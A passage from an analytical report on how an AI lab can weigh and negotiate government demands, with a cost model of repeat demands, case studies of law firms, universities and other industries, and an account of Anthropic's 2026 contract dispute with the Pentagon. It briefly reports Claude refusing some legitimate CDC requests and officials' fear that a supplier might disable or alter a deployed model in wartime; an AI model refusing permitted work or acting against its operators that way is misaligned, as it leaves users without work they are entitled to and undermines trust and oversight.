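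A lab that withholds everything at once gives up its influence. Thomas and Worrall recall that the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka in 1963 because Sri Lanka had nationalized the petrol distribution of three oil companies. Sri Lanka then nationalized nearly all the rest, since it had no aid left to lose. A lab would do better to withhold one service and keep supplying the others, and it should never withhold safety testing or warnings about flaws.

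### A model of repeat demands

Suppose officials ask Alder, the imaginary lab, for a discount that it could reasonably trade. Alder wants to compare two policies, always conceding and always refusing. It needs six estimates:

- c, the cost of conceding once
- p, the probability that conceding leads to a repeat demand
- K, the cost of the punishment if officials retaliate for a refusal
- q, the probability that they retaliate
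- r, the probability that refusing leads to a repeat demand
- d, the weight Alder gives to costs one round later, so that d = 0.9 counts a future cost of 10 as 9 today

If Alder always concedes, it pays c now. With probability p it then faces the same situation again, one round later. Its total expected cost C is therefore c + dpC, which gives:

C = c / (1 − dp)

If it always refuses, it expects to lose qK now and faces a repeat demand with probability r. By the same reasoning, its total expected cost R is:

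R = qK / (1 − dr)

Let c = 10, K = 100, d = 0.9 and r = 0.2. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | Always concede | Always refuse | Cheaper policy |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| A single demand, q = 0.3 | 10 | 30 | Concede |
| p = 0.8, q = 0.3 | 35.7 | 36.6 | Nearly equal |
| p = 0.3, q = 0.3 | 13.7 | 36.6 | Concede |
| p = 0.8, q = 0.2 | 35.7 | 24.4 | Refuse |

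A lab that treats each demand as the only one will concede far too readily if officials are likely to return with more. In the second row, repeat demands more than triple the loss from conceding and remove nearly all of its advantage.

Raising each estimate in the second row by a tenth, one at a time, shows which matters most. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.88 adds 12.4 to the cost of conceding. Raising q or K adds only 3.7 to the cost of refusing, and raising r adds less than 1. Changing d matters about as much as changing p, but d describes Alder's own patience, which Alder doesn't have to guess. It is therefore most important to guess well how likely officials are to come back after a concession.

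This holds only when repeat demands are likely. At p = 0.3, raising p by 0.1 adds only 0.5, and the chance of retaliation matters more. Alder can also calculate how likely retaliation must be before it would lose less by conceding than by refusing. The threshold is about 11 percent when p is 0.3, 29 percent when p is 0.8, and 43 percent when p is 0.9.

In the last row, conceding once and refusing afterwards would give Alder a loss of 27.6, which is better than always conceding but worse than refusing from the start. Each new demand puts Alder in the same position as the first, so if refusing a later demand is the better policy, so is refusing the first.

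The case for refusing also assumes that a refusal discourages officials from returning. If they were just as likely to return after a refusal, with r = 0.8, the loss from refusing would be 107 in the second row, and conceding would be much better. Anthropic's experience is ambiguous evidence. It refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and faced export controls from the Commerce Department in June, but the controls responded to a different concern.

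Alder can estimate p and q from how the same officials treated law firms, universities and others after they conceded or refused. K is harder to estimate, because much of the damage can come from people who aren't officials. Axios noted in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement against Anthropic, read literally, would have made Nvidia stop selling chips to the company. CFR found no authority for such a broad demand in either relevant statute, but several defence contractors had already begun to switch to other AI providers.

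### What the model leaves out

The table includes only Alder's costs. It would be the same if a concession that cost Alder 10 also exposed the public to harm worth 1,000. The calculation is therefore useful only for concessions that don't endanger outsiders, such as discounts.

The model also leaves out competitors. If Birch has already conceded, officials lose little by punishing Alder because they have a replacement, which probably raises q. If Birch also refuses, officials have a worse fallback and more reason to compromise.

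Foreign governments that learn of Alder's discount might ask for their own, so one concession could lead to several more demands. The American government also has a reputation to protect. According to Axios, venture capitalists long avoided most startups that dealt heavily with government because they found the politics too volatile, though many have recently become less cautious. Officials who want private money to keep flowing into AI therefore have a reason to keep their promises, which should lower p.

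Finally, the model assumes that Alder can make the same concession repeatedly. Alder can cut a price many times, but it can delete a particular limit on use only once. If officials want nothing else, conceding costs 10 in total. If they move on to something more valuable, the total rises quickly. For example, if each demand costs a fifth more than the one before and p = 0.8, always conceding costs 73.5 instead of 35.7, and refusing costs much less. Vernon's theory gives a reason to expect such growth, since officials can ask for more as a lab's investments become harder to abandon.

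### Questions to ask before signing

**Who can revoke the benefit?** Alder should ask which agency grants the benefit, under what legal power, and whether one official can cancel it without giving reasons. It should also list the other agencies that could take the benefit away by other means. If the Commerce Department offers an export permit while the Pentagon is considering a supply-chain risk designation, Alder needs an answer from both.

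**Is it written down?** In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to share its revenue from H20 sales to China with the US government. Its finance chief later said the government had expressed an "expectation" of 15 percent but "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement" (Fortune, 2025). A company in that position can't be sure what it owes or what it will get for paying. Alder should get a written agreement signed by someone with the authority to sign it. Given *Winstar*, the agreement should also state who bears the loss if the law changes.

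**Does the benefit arrive before the concession?** Each side may want the other to go first, since either could break its word. They can solve this by exchanging in stages. Alder could start its discount on the day the permit takes effect and renew it each year that the permit remains in force. If officials withdrew the permit, Alder would have given away at most one year's discount. This doesn't work for information, which can't be taken back, so a promise of future favours is a poor reason to share it.

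A commitment made by statute usually lasts longer than one made by executive order, and either lasts longer than a private understanding, but none is certain to survive an election. Feng and Allyn describe how quickly Trump reorganized the semiconductor subsidies that Congress had authorized under Biden.

Secrecy adds to the danger because a new administration can portray a hidden favour as corrupt. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, a Bank of Canada paper, examined seizures of foreign investments worldwide between 1990 and 2014. Stronger protections for investors were associated with more seizures, but only where people perceived the government as highly corrupt. The paper's theory attributes the seizures to illicit deals under contracts that outsiders couldn't fully see. Those investors were foreign companies, so the comparison with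 an American lab is loose. Even so, Alder would find it easier to defend a published permit with a stated reason than a favour that its competitors discover after an election.

If the answers are poor, Alder might still sign, but it should value the benefit only for the time it can reasonably expect to keep it. A permit that might disappear when officials next change could justify a small discount for a year, but not a concession that Alder can never take back.

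## What happened to other industries that made deals

A lab using the model of repeat demands has to guess how often officials make new demands after a concession and how often they punish a refusal. The closest evidence comes from other industries. Law firms, universities and drugmakers have bargained with the same administration that now deals with AI labs. Carmakers bargained with California in 2019 against the federal government's wishes, and Apple reportedly bargained with China in 2016.

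### Law firms

In early 2025 Trump signed executive orders against law firms that had worked for his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances, and made government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure rule threatened firms that had large corporate clients, because a client could protect its government contracts by changing lawyers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, had also demanded information from several firms about their hiring.

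Paul Weiss, the first firm to settle, promised $40 million of free legal work on 20 March 2025. Eight more firms followed within about three weeks. Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank and Cadwalader promised $100 million each, while Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Simpson Thacher and A&O Shearman promised $125 million each. Best Law Firms' *DEI and Pro Bono Crumble as Trump Bulldozes Big Law* lists these pledges, which total $940 million. The firms also agreed to end or revise their diversity programmes.

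The later firms promised more than Paul Weiss even though they faced less immediate danger. Trump had already signed an order against Paul Weiss, while Skadden had only learned that one was coming, according to a message from its executive partner to staff that Fortune (2025) published. In mid-April, Axios expected the total to keep growing (*As Big Law folds to Trump, some D.C. firms are fighting*, 2025), but no tenth firm settled.

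In return, the firms mostly got relief from threats. *Trump reaches deals with 5 law firms* (2025) reports that the administration agreed to withdraw the commission's letters to four of them. Trump cancelled his order against Paul Weiss and issued none against the other eight. The firms later defended the deals to lawmakers by saying that such orders would have put their clients' government contracts at risk, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firms defend pro bono deals with Trump*.

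It is hard to tell how much work the law firms have done under their deals with the Trump administration. Bloomberg Law reported in June 2025 that the firms were changing little, because the terms were vague and judges had begun to strike down the orders against their competitors. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals?* reports that by August some firms had helped with trade deals, but others seemed reluctant to take on conservative causes, and a few were opposing the administration in court. OPB's *Trump's deals with law firms* (2025) reports that veteran lawyers doubt the agreements are legally valid. If they are right, neither side can easily hold the other to its promises.

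Vague terms also let Trump ask for more. In April 2025, when only four firms had settled, he told coal miners he would direct the firms to help their industry with leasing and use them to negotiate tariffs, according to ABA Journal's *After 4 BigLaw firms reach deals with Trump*. Stephen Gillers, a legal ethics scholar, told Bloomberg Law that Trump might want the firms' help even after leaving office.

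The American Bar Association, which was suing to stop the attacks on law firms, wanted to see the messages of Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the deals without holding a government job. In July 2026, the Justice Department responded by subpoenaing the same information from the nine firms that had settled and the four that had sued. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that some of the settling firms feared a new executive order if they resisted. Settling didn't cause the demand, since the firms that sued received it too, but it left the settling firms with more to lose by contesting it.

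Paul Weiss also lost more than 260 lawyers in the year after its deal, 70 percent more than in the year before, while its hiring fell by about a quarter, Strom (2026) reports in *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later*. One, a former chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, joined a firm that had sued. However, few of those who left have publicly blamed the deal, and the firm's chairman stepped down in February 2026 over his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which may explain some of the later departures. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *Big Law Firms Who Surrendered to Trump's Demands Ended up Losing* (2026) argues that the settling firms in general lost partners and clients. The legal commentator David Lat thought they hadn't done so badly, according to Masnick, who disagrees.

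Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey challenged Trump's orders against them in court, and all four won. The orders openly stated Trump's grievances, so judges readily found that the orders violated the firms' freedom of speech. When Strom wrote in March 2026, Trump had not targeted another law firm since those rulings. That month the Justice Department told the appeals court that it would drop its appeals, then reversed itself. After the hearing in May, a lawyer who follows the litigation said that reviving the suspension of security clearances was one of the government's few chances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*.

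The four firms still had trouble with the government after they won. Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case* reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department again asked a judge to stop Susman Godfrey from representing the American Bar Association.

People outside these disputes were also worse off. Strom reports that many large firms now avoid free work on immigration cases. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that firms it usually worked with had stopped taking new cases "due to messaging from the White House".

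### Universities

In March 2025 the administration cancelled about $400 million of Columbia University's federal grants and contracts, accusing the university of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment. The administration then demanded that Columbia adopt stricter discipline, limit masks at protests and accept outside control of the department that teaches Middle Eastern studies.

Columbia accepted most of these demands on 21 March, but didn't get the money back. In May federal health officials declared that it had violated civil rights law. In June the Education Department told Columbia's accreditor that the university no longer met its standards. In July Columbia agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle employment claims, and to accept an outside monitor.

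Columbia got much more from the July agreement than from its first concession in March, which it made hoping that the money would follow. The agreement restored most of the grants and closed several investigations. It was signed and public, and it stated that nothing in it gave the government authority over hiring, admissions or academic speech.

Harvard received broader demands in April 2025, including audits of its staff and students for "viewpoint diversity". It refused publicly, and within hours the government froze $2.2 billion of its grants. The administration later tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, but a judge blocked the move. In September a federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful, partly because it punished Harvard for its speech. The government appealed in December, and in February 2026 Trump said he wanted $1 billion from the university. Harvard had ended its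 2025 financial year with a deficit of $113 million.

Other universities found that settling didn't stop the requests. In October 2025 the administration asked nine universities to sign a compact covering admissions, fees and campus speech, and offered them preference in federal funding. Two of the nine, Brown and the University of Pennsylvania, had already signed agreements with the administration that July. Both declined the compact. Brown's written terms gave it a good reason to refuse. As its president pointed out, the July agreement recognised limits on federal power over teaching that the compact left out.

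### Drugmakers

In July 2025 Trump wrote to seventeen large drug companies, demanding that they charge Americans no more than patients pay in other rich countries. In September he threatened a 100 percent tariff on imported branded drugs from 1 October. The day before the tariff was due, Pfizer agreed to lower its Medicaid prices and promised investment in return for a three-year exemption. Other companies accepted similar terms, and by mid-January 2026 sixteen of the seventeen had agreed.

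The drugmakers may have given up less than the announcements implied. Medicaid already received large discounts by law, and the companies kept most of the details confidential, so outsiders can't compare the new prices with the old ones. Investors seemed to think Pfizer had done well, since its shares rose on the day of the announcement.

In January 2026 the administration asked Congress to write the pricing terms into law, which would turn a temporary bargain into a permanent obligation. A company that had settled might welcome this if the law also bound its competitors, but it could no longer return to its old prices when its exemption ended.

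No company in this group had refused outright by then and waited to see what happened, so we can't tell from this case what the consequences of refusing would have been. But the case does show how quickly the rest of an industry can follow after one large company settles.

### Carmakers

In 2019 the federal government planned to freeze emission standards for new cars at their 2020 level, but California wanted carmakers to keep cutting emissions. In July, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed to cut emissions by 3.7 percent a year through the 2026 model year and not to challenge California's authority to set its own standards. In return, California accepted a slower pace than the existing rules required, and the companies could plan to sell the same cars throughout the country.

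The trouble came from the federal government, which wasn't part of the deal. Trump attacked the companies publicly in August, and by early September the Justice Department was investigating whether they had broken antitrust law by agreeing with each other on emissions. John Elias, a lawyer in the department, later told Congress that the department's political leaders had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump's remarks. The department closed it in February 2020 without taking action.

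California completed binding agreements with the four companies and Volvo that August. It later added a requirement that every carmaker, whether or not it had settled, sell a rising share of electric cars. Congress and Trump overturned the requirement in June 2025.

General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler had refused to join. They supported the federal government in court, and California stopped buying their cars for its state fleet. After Joe Biden won the 2020 election, General Motors changed sides within weeks, and the other two withdrew from the litigation the following February. All the carmakers took some risk, because each had to guess which government would win.

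### Apple in China

The Information reported in 2021 that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had signed a five-year agreement with China's economic planning agency in May 2016. Chinese regulators had recently closed Apple's online book and film stores, and officials thought the company contributed too little to the local economy. Apple reportedly promised to invest and spend more than $275 billion, buy more parts from local suppliers, and help Chinese manufacturers develop advanced technology. The authorities promised support in general terms.

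Apple's annual sales in Greater China rose from $48.5 billion in the 2016 financial year to $68.4 billion in 2021. Nobody can say how much of this growth came from the agreement, because neither side has published it and the popularity of Apple's phones could also explain the increase.

China made further demands after the agreement. In 2017 Apple removed apps that let users get around China's internet censorship, and in 2018 it moved Chinese customers' cloud data to a company backed by a provincial government. But China imposed these requirements through laws that also covered other companies, so Apple might have faced them without the agreement.

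Google withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010 because it no longer wanted to censor results, and the search engine hasn't returned. Google is a poor comparison for a phone maker, because a search engine threatens a censor more than a phone does, and Google had no factories in China that local jobs depended on.

### Do payments reduce trouble with officials?

These five cases are too few to show whether firms that pay usually get an easier time. Economists have studied that question with data on thousands of firms, though most of the data concern bribery.

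The lawful deals above differ from bribes, which officials take secretly and illegally. A company can openly agree to a price cut that benefits the public. The research on bribery is still relevant because a lawful concession, like a bribe, may encourage officials to create the problem that it removes.

Some scholars once argued that bribes make a bad bureaucracy work faster, because a firm in a hurry can pay to get a permit in ten days instead of the usual ninety. This assumes that the ninety days are fixed. Kaufmann and Wei (1999), in *Does “Grease Money” Speed Up the Wheels of Commerce?*, asked what happens if officials can choose the delay for each firm.

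In their model, an official first sets a burden h for a firm, such as a long review. The firm then pays a bribe b, which removes part of the burden. The burden that remains, r, is:

r = h − s(b)

The function s(b) describes how much relief a bribe buys, with each extra dollar buying less than the one before. The firm weighs the remaining burden against the cost of the bribe, and it leaves altogether if h, the burden before any bribe, goes above some limit. The official wants as large a bribe as possible and so sets h exactly at that limit.

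Suppose, for illustration, that a bribe of b removes 2√b units of burden, and that a remaining burden of r costs the firm r²/2. One firm will leave if the burden goes above 3, and another will tolerate up to 6. Each then chooses the bribe that minimises its total cost:

| | Less tolerant firm | More tolerant firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Burden the official sets | 3 | 6 |
| Bribe the firm chooses | 1 | 4 |
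| Burden that remains | 1 | 2 |
| Total cost with the bribe | 1.5 | 6 |
| Total cost if it pays nothing | 4.5 | 18 |

Once the official has set the burden, both firms save money by paying. But the firm that pays four times as much still has twice the burden of the other, because the official gave it a heavier one to begin with.

Kaufmann and Wei used three mid-1990s surveys of managers to test whether bribes saved firms time. The main survey covered 2,827 firms in 58 countries. Managers used one seven-point scale to rate how common irregular payments were and another to rate how much time senior management spent dealing with the bureaucracy. If bribes saved time, firms reporting more bribery should have reported less time with officials.

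Firms that reported more bribery also reported spending more management time dealing with officials. Among firms in the same country, each extra point on the bribery scale was associated with 0.27 more points on the time scale. Also allowing for industry, firm size, foreign ownership and the weight of regulation reduced the figure to 0.17. In a second survey, of 3,866 firms in 73 countries, each extra point on a six-point bribery scale was associated with about two more percentage points of senior managers' time. In a third survey, firms reporting more bribery also complained more about the cost of capital, although better access to cheap loans is one of the favours that bribes might buy.

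A manager who dislikes the government might exaggerate both the bribes and the wasted time. To check this, Kaufmann and Wei measured how harshly each manager judged things such as roads and power supplies compared with other managers in the same country. They called the measure "Kvetch", after the Yiddish word for a habitual complainer. Allowing for it reduced some of the estimates, but the link between bribery and wasted time remained.

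The surveys don't prove that paying bribes causes delay. The questions covered irregular payments in general, and Kaufmann and Wei had to assume that a manager's rating reflected the firm's own experience. A firm that needs many permits may also pay more and spend more time with officials. In a later paper, *Deals and Delays*, Caroline Freund, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Bob Rijkers object that Kaufmann and Wei didn't look at actual waiting times or compare different dealings of the same firm.

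The later paper did both, using World Bank surveys from 107 countries, as Brookings' *Does Bribery Speed Up Bureaucracy?* explains. Firms that officials asked for bribes waited about one and a half times as long as other firms for a construction permit, an operating licence or an electricity connection. Contrary to the older theory, the abstract of *Deals and Delays* also reports no sign that bribes worked better where regulation was heavier. These results make it less likely that the earlier finding came only from disgruntled managers, although officials may still ask for bribes most often in cases that were already slow.

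Labs can learn from how the point at which a firm would leave affects what officials demand. Kaufmann and Wei accept that a firm facing a corrupt official may be acting rationally when it pays a bribe. But they argue that businesses as a group would gain from laws that let them credibly refuse, because officials would then have less reason to create the burden. A lab may get the same protection if officials believe it cannot make a certain concession. The temptation to invent delays should be weaker in a lab's case, though, because an official who takes a bribe keeps the money, while one who obtains a discount for a government department gains at most some credit for it.

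### Did political donations help firms escape tariffs?

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied lawful payments to American politicians. From 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on most imports from China and let companies apply for exemptions product by product. The US Trade Representative decided each application alone. Its published criteria included whether the tariff would harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether China considered the product strategically important.

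The authors matched applications to publicly traded companies and obtained 7,015 applications with complete data. Officials had approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6 percent. The authors then estimated how the chance of approval varied with each company's spending on lobbying and with donations from its political action committee, a fund through which its employees and associates give to candidates. They measured both relative to the company's assets, using figures from the 2016 election cycle, before anyone knew about the tariffs. They also accounted for the company's size, profitability and industry, the type of product and the stated criteria.

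| Difference between applications | Change in chance of approval, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| More donations to Republicans | +3.94 |
| More donations to Democrats | −3.40 |
| More spending on lobbying | +2.15 |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 |
| Finished product instead of a part | −1.71 |

In the first three rows, "more" means one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ. For donations to Republicans, this was only about $6 per million dollars of assets. With that increase, a company with average chances of approval would have gone from roughly 15 percent to 19 percent. Approval went with a rise of about half a percent in the company's share price over five days, or $51 million for a typical applicant.

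The penalty for supporting Democrats is the most revealing result. Lobbying might help because it gives officials useful information about a product, but officials can't learn from a donation to the other party whether a tariff would do harm. Fotak and colleagues therefore conclude that officials were rewarding friends and punishing opponents.

Donors weren't a random group, so the paper tested other explanations. It excluded companies from Republican states and the industries that give most to Republicans, and controlled for employment and exposure to political risk. The results for donations held up, but the result for lobbying became statistically uncertain in several of these tests, so it deserves less confidence.

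The study estimates that products on a list of China's strategic industries were 67 percentage points less likely to get an exemption, and explains that officials virtually never approved them. Yet its summary statistics show that such products made up 62 percent of approved applications and only 35 percent of rejected ones. This conflict casts doubt on the claim that the stated criteria mattered most. The donation results are more reliable, because they were similar when the analysis left out the criteria.

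The study also covers exemptions from tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the Commerce Department handled more openly. The department published applications and invited comments, and an inspector general oversaw the process. Among 14,671 requests, political spending had no detectable connection with approval. Oversight may explain the difference, but officials also approved nearly 89 percent of these requests, so approvals were much less scarce.

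The donations came at least two years before the applications, so companies weren't bargaining for a particular exemption. The study shows that officials with wide discretion can favour their supporters even when they have published sensible criteria. The findings concern a single administration, as the authors note in a summary for the Cato Institute. An AI lab that had backed the wrong party might be treated poorly for a reason that no concession in the present negotiation could remove.

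### Comparing organisations that chose differently

The organisations that fought seem to have done better than those that settled, but they were also different to begin with. Harvard had an endowment of more than $50 billion, over three times Columbia's, and could survive longer without federal money. The four law firms that sued were challenging orders that had already been signed. Skadden had only been warned of an order when it settled, so it would have found it harder to sue.

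Paul Weiss is a fairer comparison because, like the four firms that sued, it had received an order. Settling got rid of its order in six days. But judges temporarily blocked the main parts of the other firms' orders within about a week after they were signed, and all four firms had final rulings from the lower courts by the end of June 2025. Paul Weiss therefore gained little time for its $40 million, though it did gain certainty, since nobody knew in March that every judge would rule the same way.

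Each firm's choice also affected the others. The firms that settled could leave most of the promised work undone, partly because their competitors had taken the risk of refusing and were winning in court. If all thirteen had settled, no judge would have ruled on Trump's orders, and he could have issued more. He might have stopped sooner if all of them had sued.

Secrecy also skews the evidence. Newspapers report the settlements that go wrong, while a company whose deal works has little reason to discuss it. The drugmakers' terms are confidential and might be generous or nearly worthless. Most of the American deals are also less than two years old, and the president who made them is still in office, so there is no evidence yet of how a new administration would treat the companies that signed.

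The sequence of events within each case is more reliable evidence than the contrast between winners and losers. Officials made further demands of Columbia after its first concession, of Brown and Pennsylvania after their agreements, and of the law firms within weeks. A lab should therefore assume that another demand is likely if it concedes to this administration. It shouldn't assume that refusing will discourage officials, because although the law firms that sued faced no new orders, Harvard faced one demand after another. If Alder's position resembled Harvard's, the earlier example's 20 percent chance of a further demand after refusal would be far too low.

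### What carries over to AI labs

The law firms' experience is most relevant to AI labs when officials pressure a company through its customers. The orders against the firms made contractors reveal which law firms they used, and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic made contractors reconsider which AI models they used. In both cases the government could do more damage by frightening customers than by ending its own business with the company. Before refusing a government's demands, a lab should estimate how much business it could lose this way and ask its largest customers how they would react.

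Labs also depend on skilled employees who can easily find other work. The departures from Paul Weiss suggest that a lab should consider, before settling, that employees may resign, particularly if many of them joined because of its safety commitments.

The carmakers' case matters for any lab caught between Washington and a state. A promise to California might protect a lab there but provoke the federal government, and several labs that made the promise together could face an antitrust inquiry even if they had done nothing wrong. Labs should take legal advice before agreeing on common terms, and each should record its own reasons for accepting them.

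A lab can't count on winning in court as easily as the law firms and Harvard did. Those cases depended on freedom of speech, and the government had put its grievances in writing. Officials who restrict a model will usually cite national security, where judges are more reluctant to overrule them. Even the law firms' weakest issue on appeal was security clearances. A lab with evidence of retaliation is in a better position, but it may have to prove a motive that officials haven't written down.

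The law firms could also settle and then do very little, but a lab often can't. Once it has given officials a model or removed a restriction on use, it can't stall while it waits for a competitor to win in court. A vague promise of "cooperation" is therefore more dangerous for a lab than a vague promise of free legal work was for Skadden.

But the government needs the labs' products more than it needed anything from Harvard or Paul Weiss, which gives a lab some protection as long as its model stays ahead.

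Delay hurts labs more than it hurt the universities. Harvard waited nearly five months for a ruling on its grants, and its laboratories could still use the money when it arrived. If officials hold back Alder's newest model for five months, Birch may release a better one before a judge rules in Alder's favour.

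## Negotiating government contracts and limits on use

A government department that buys an AI model is a customer as well as a regulator, so a lab can try to use the contract to define how officials may use the model. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon are the best-documented attempt, because the lawsuit that followed made many of the emails public. The talks failed over whether the military would accept any limit on use stricter than the law.

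### Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. They could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

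These limits didn't seem to worry the Pentagon at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements of the same size that month to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

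In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits on use and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits, but not those on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

From 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He defended the surveillance limit by saying that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't anticipated, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly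 offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

Each of these reasons could one day stop applying, since Claude might become reliable enough for weapons use and Congress might update surveillance law. A lab in Anthropic's position could write conditions for ending the limits into the contract, such as the tests a model must pass before the weapons limit ends. Officials could then argue about whether the evidence meets those conditions, which is easier to settle than a disagreement about who should be in charge.

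On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services. This made a compromise less likely, because Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy. The Pentagon can fairly say that it wanted the same term from every supplier, but its threats against Anthropic were not part of any general policy.

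Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department needed it.

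Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

The talks continued even then. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest drafts, saying, "I think we are very close here." The district court thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael may also have been trying to rescue a deal that his superiors had given up on. Either way, a lab shouldn't take friendly emails and new drafts as a sign that officials have dropped their threats.

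### Why the Pentagon fought over limits Anthropic couldn't enforce

Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. Once the company handed over a finished model to the department or one of its contractors, it couldn't change the model, shut it down, or read what military users typed. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If an officer had used Claude to watch Americans, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else.

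The Pentagon still had reasons to care about the clause. Government lawyers generally expect officials to honour a contract, so a limit could stop a lawful operation even if nobody at Anthropic was monitoring it. A breach could also give Anthropic grounds to end the agreement. If one supplier kept its limits, others could ask for similar ones.

An incident in January added to the Pentagon's distrust. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic gave the court news reports that identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the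 company suggested there had been a misunderstanding. A lab that can't see how a customer uses its model will be tempted to ask around. It would do better to agree in the contract on one person in the department it can ask.

### The government's case

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the Pentagon and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who fights badly but have no such power over Amodei. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says it is worrying that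 private companies can make decisions about warfare that should belong to the state.

This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed. It is less convincing as a reason why every supplier must accept every lawful use. A use can be lawful because Congress considered and allowed it, or because Congress has not addressed it, and officials have a much stronger democratic claim in the first case. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) points out that contracts may remain open to loopholes and workarounds unless Congress passes new laws. Until it does, an "any lawful use" clause mostly leaves the decision to the executive's own lawyers.

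The government also argued that a supplier with strong views could disrupt operations. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models, since the evidence showed that it couldn't. A narrower version of the argument survived in a second case, before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

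There is some evidence that refusals can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025, the standard commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected bad faith. The military is better protected because it tests every new version before approving it for operations. But no test can cover every request a commander might make, and a refusal in combat could get people killed.

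Michael also told the district court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company "in real time" if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the limits themselves. Michael had described an offer to relax a limit, so the label "approval role" in his memo was misleading. He was right about the practical problem, though. An officer can't be expected to phone a company in San Francisco during an attack, so a lab that offers exceptions needs a faster procedure.

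Courts have so far disagreed about whether Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk was lawful. A lab drafting limits on use still has to consider the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, warns that under this ruling a company can be deemed a supply-chain risk for openly enforcing the terms of its contract.

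### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said it would not allow three uses, which it calls red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. But the contract lets the department use the model "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

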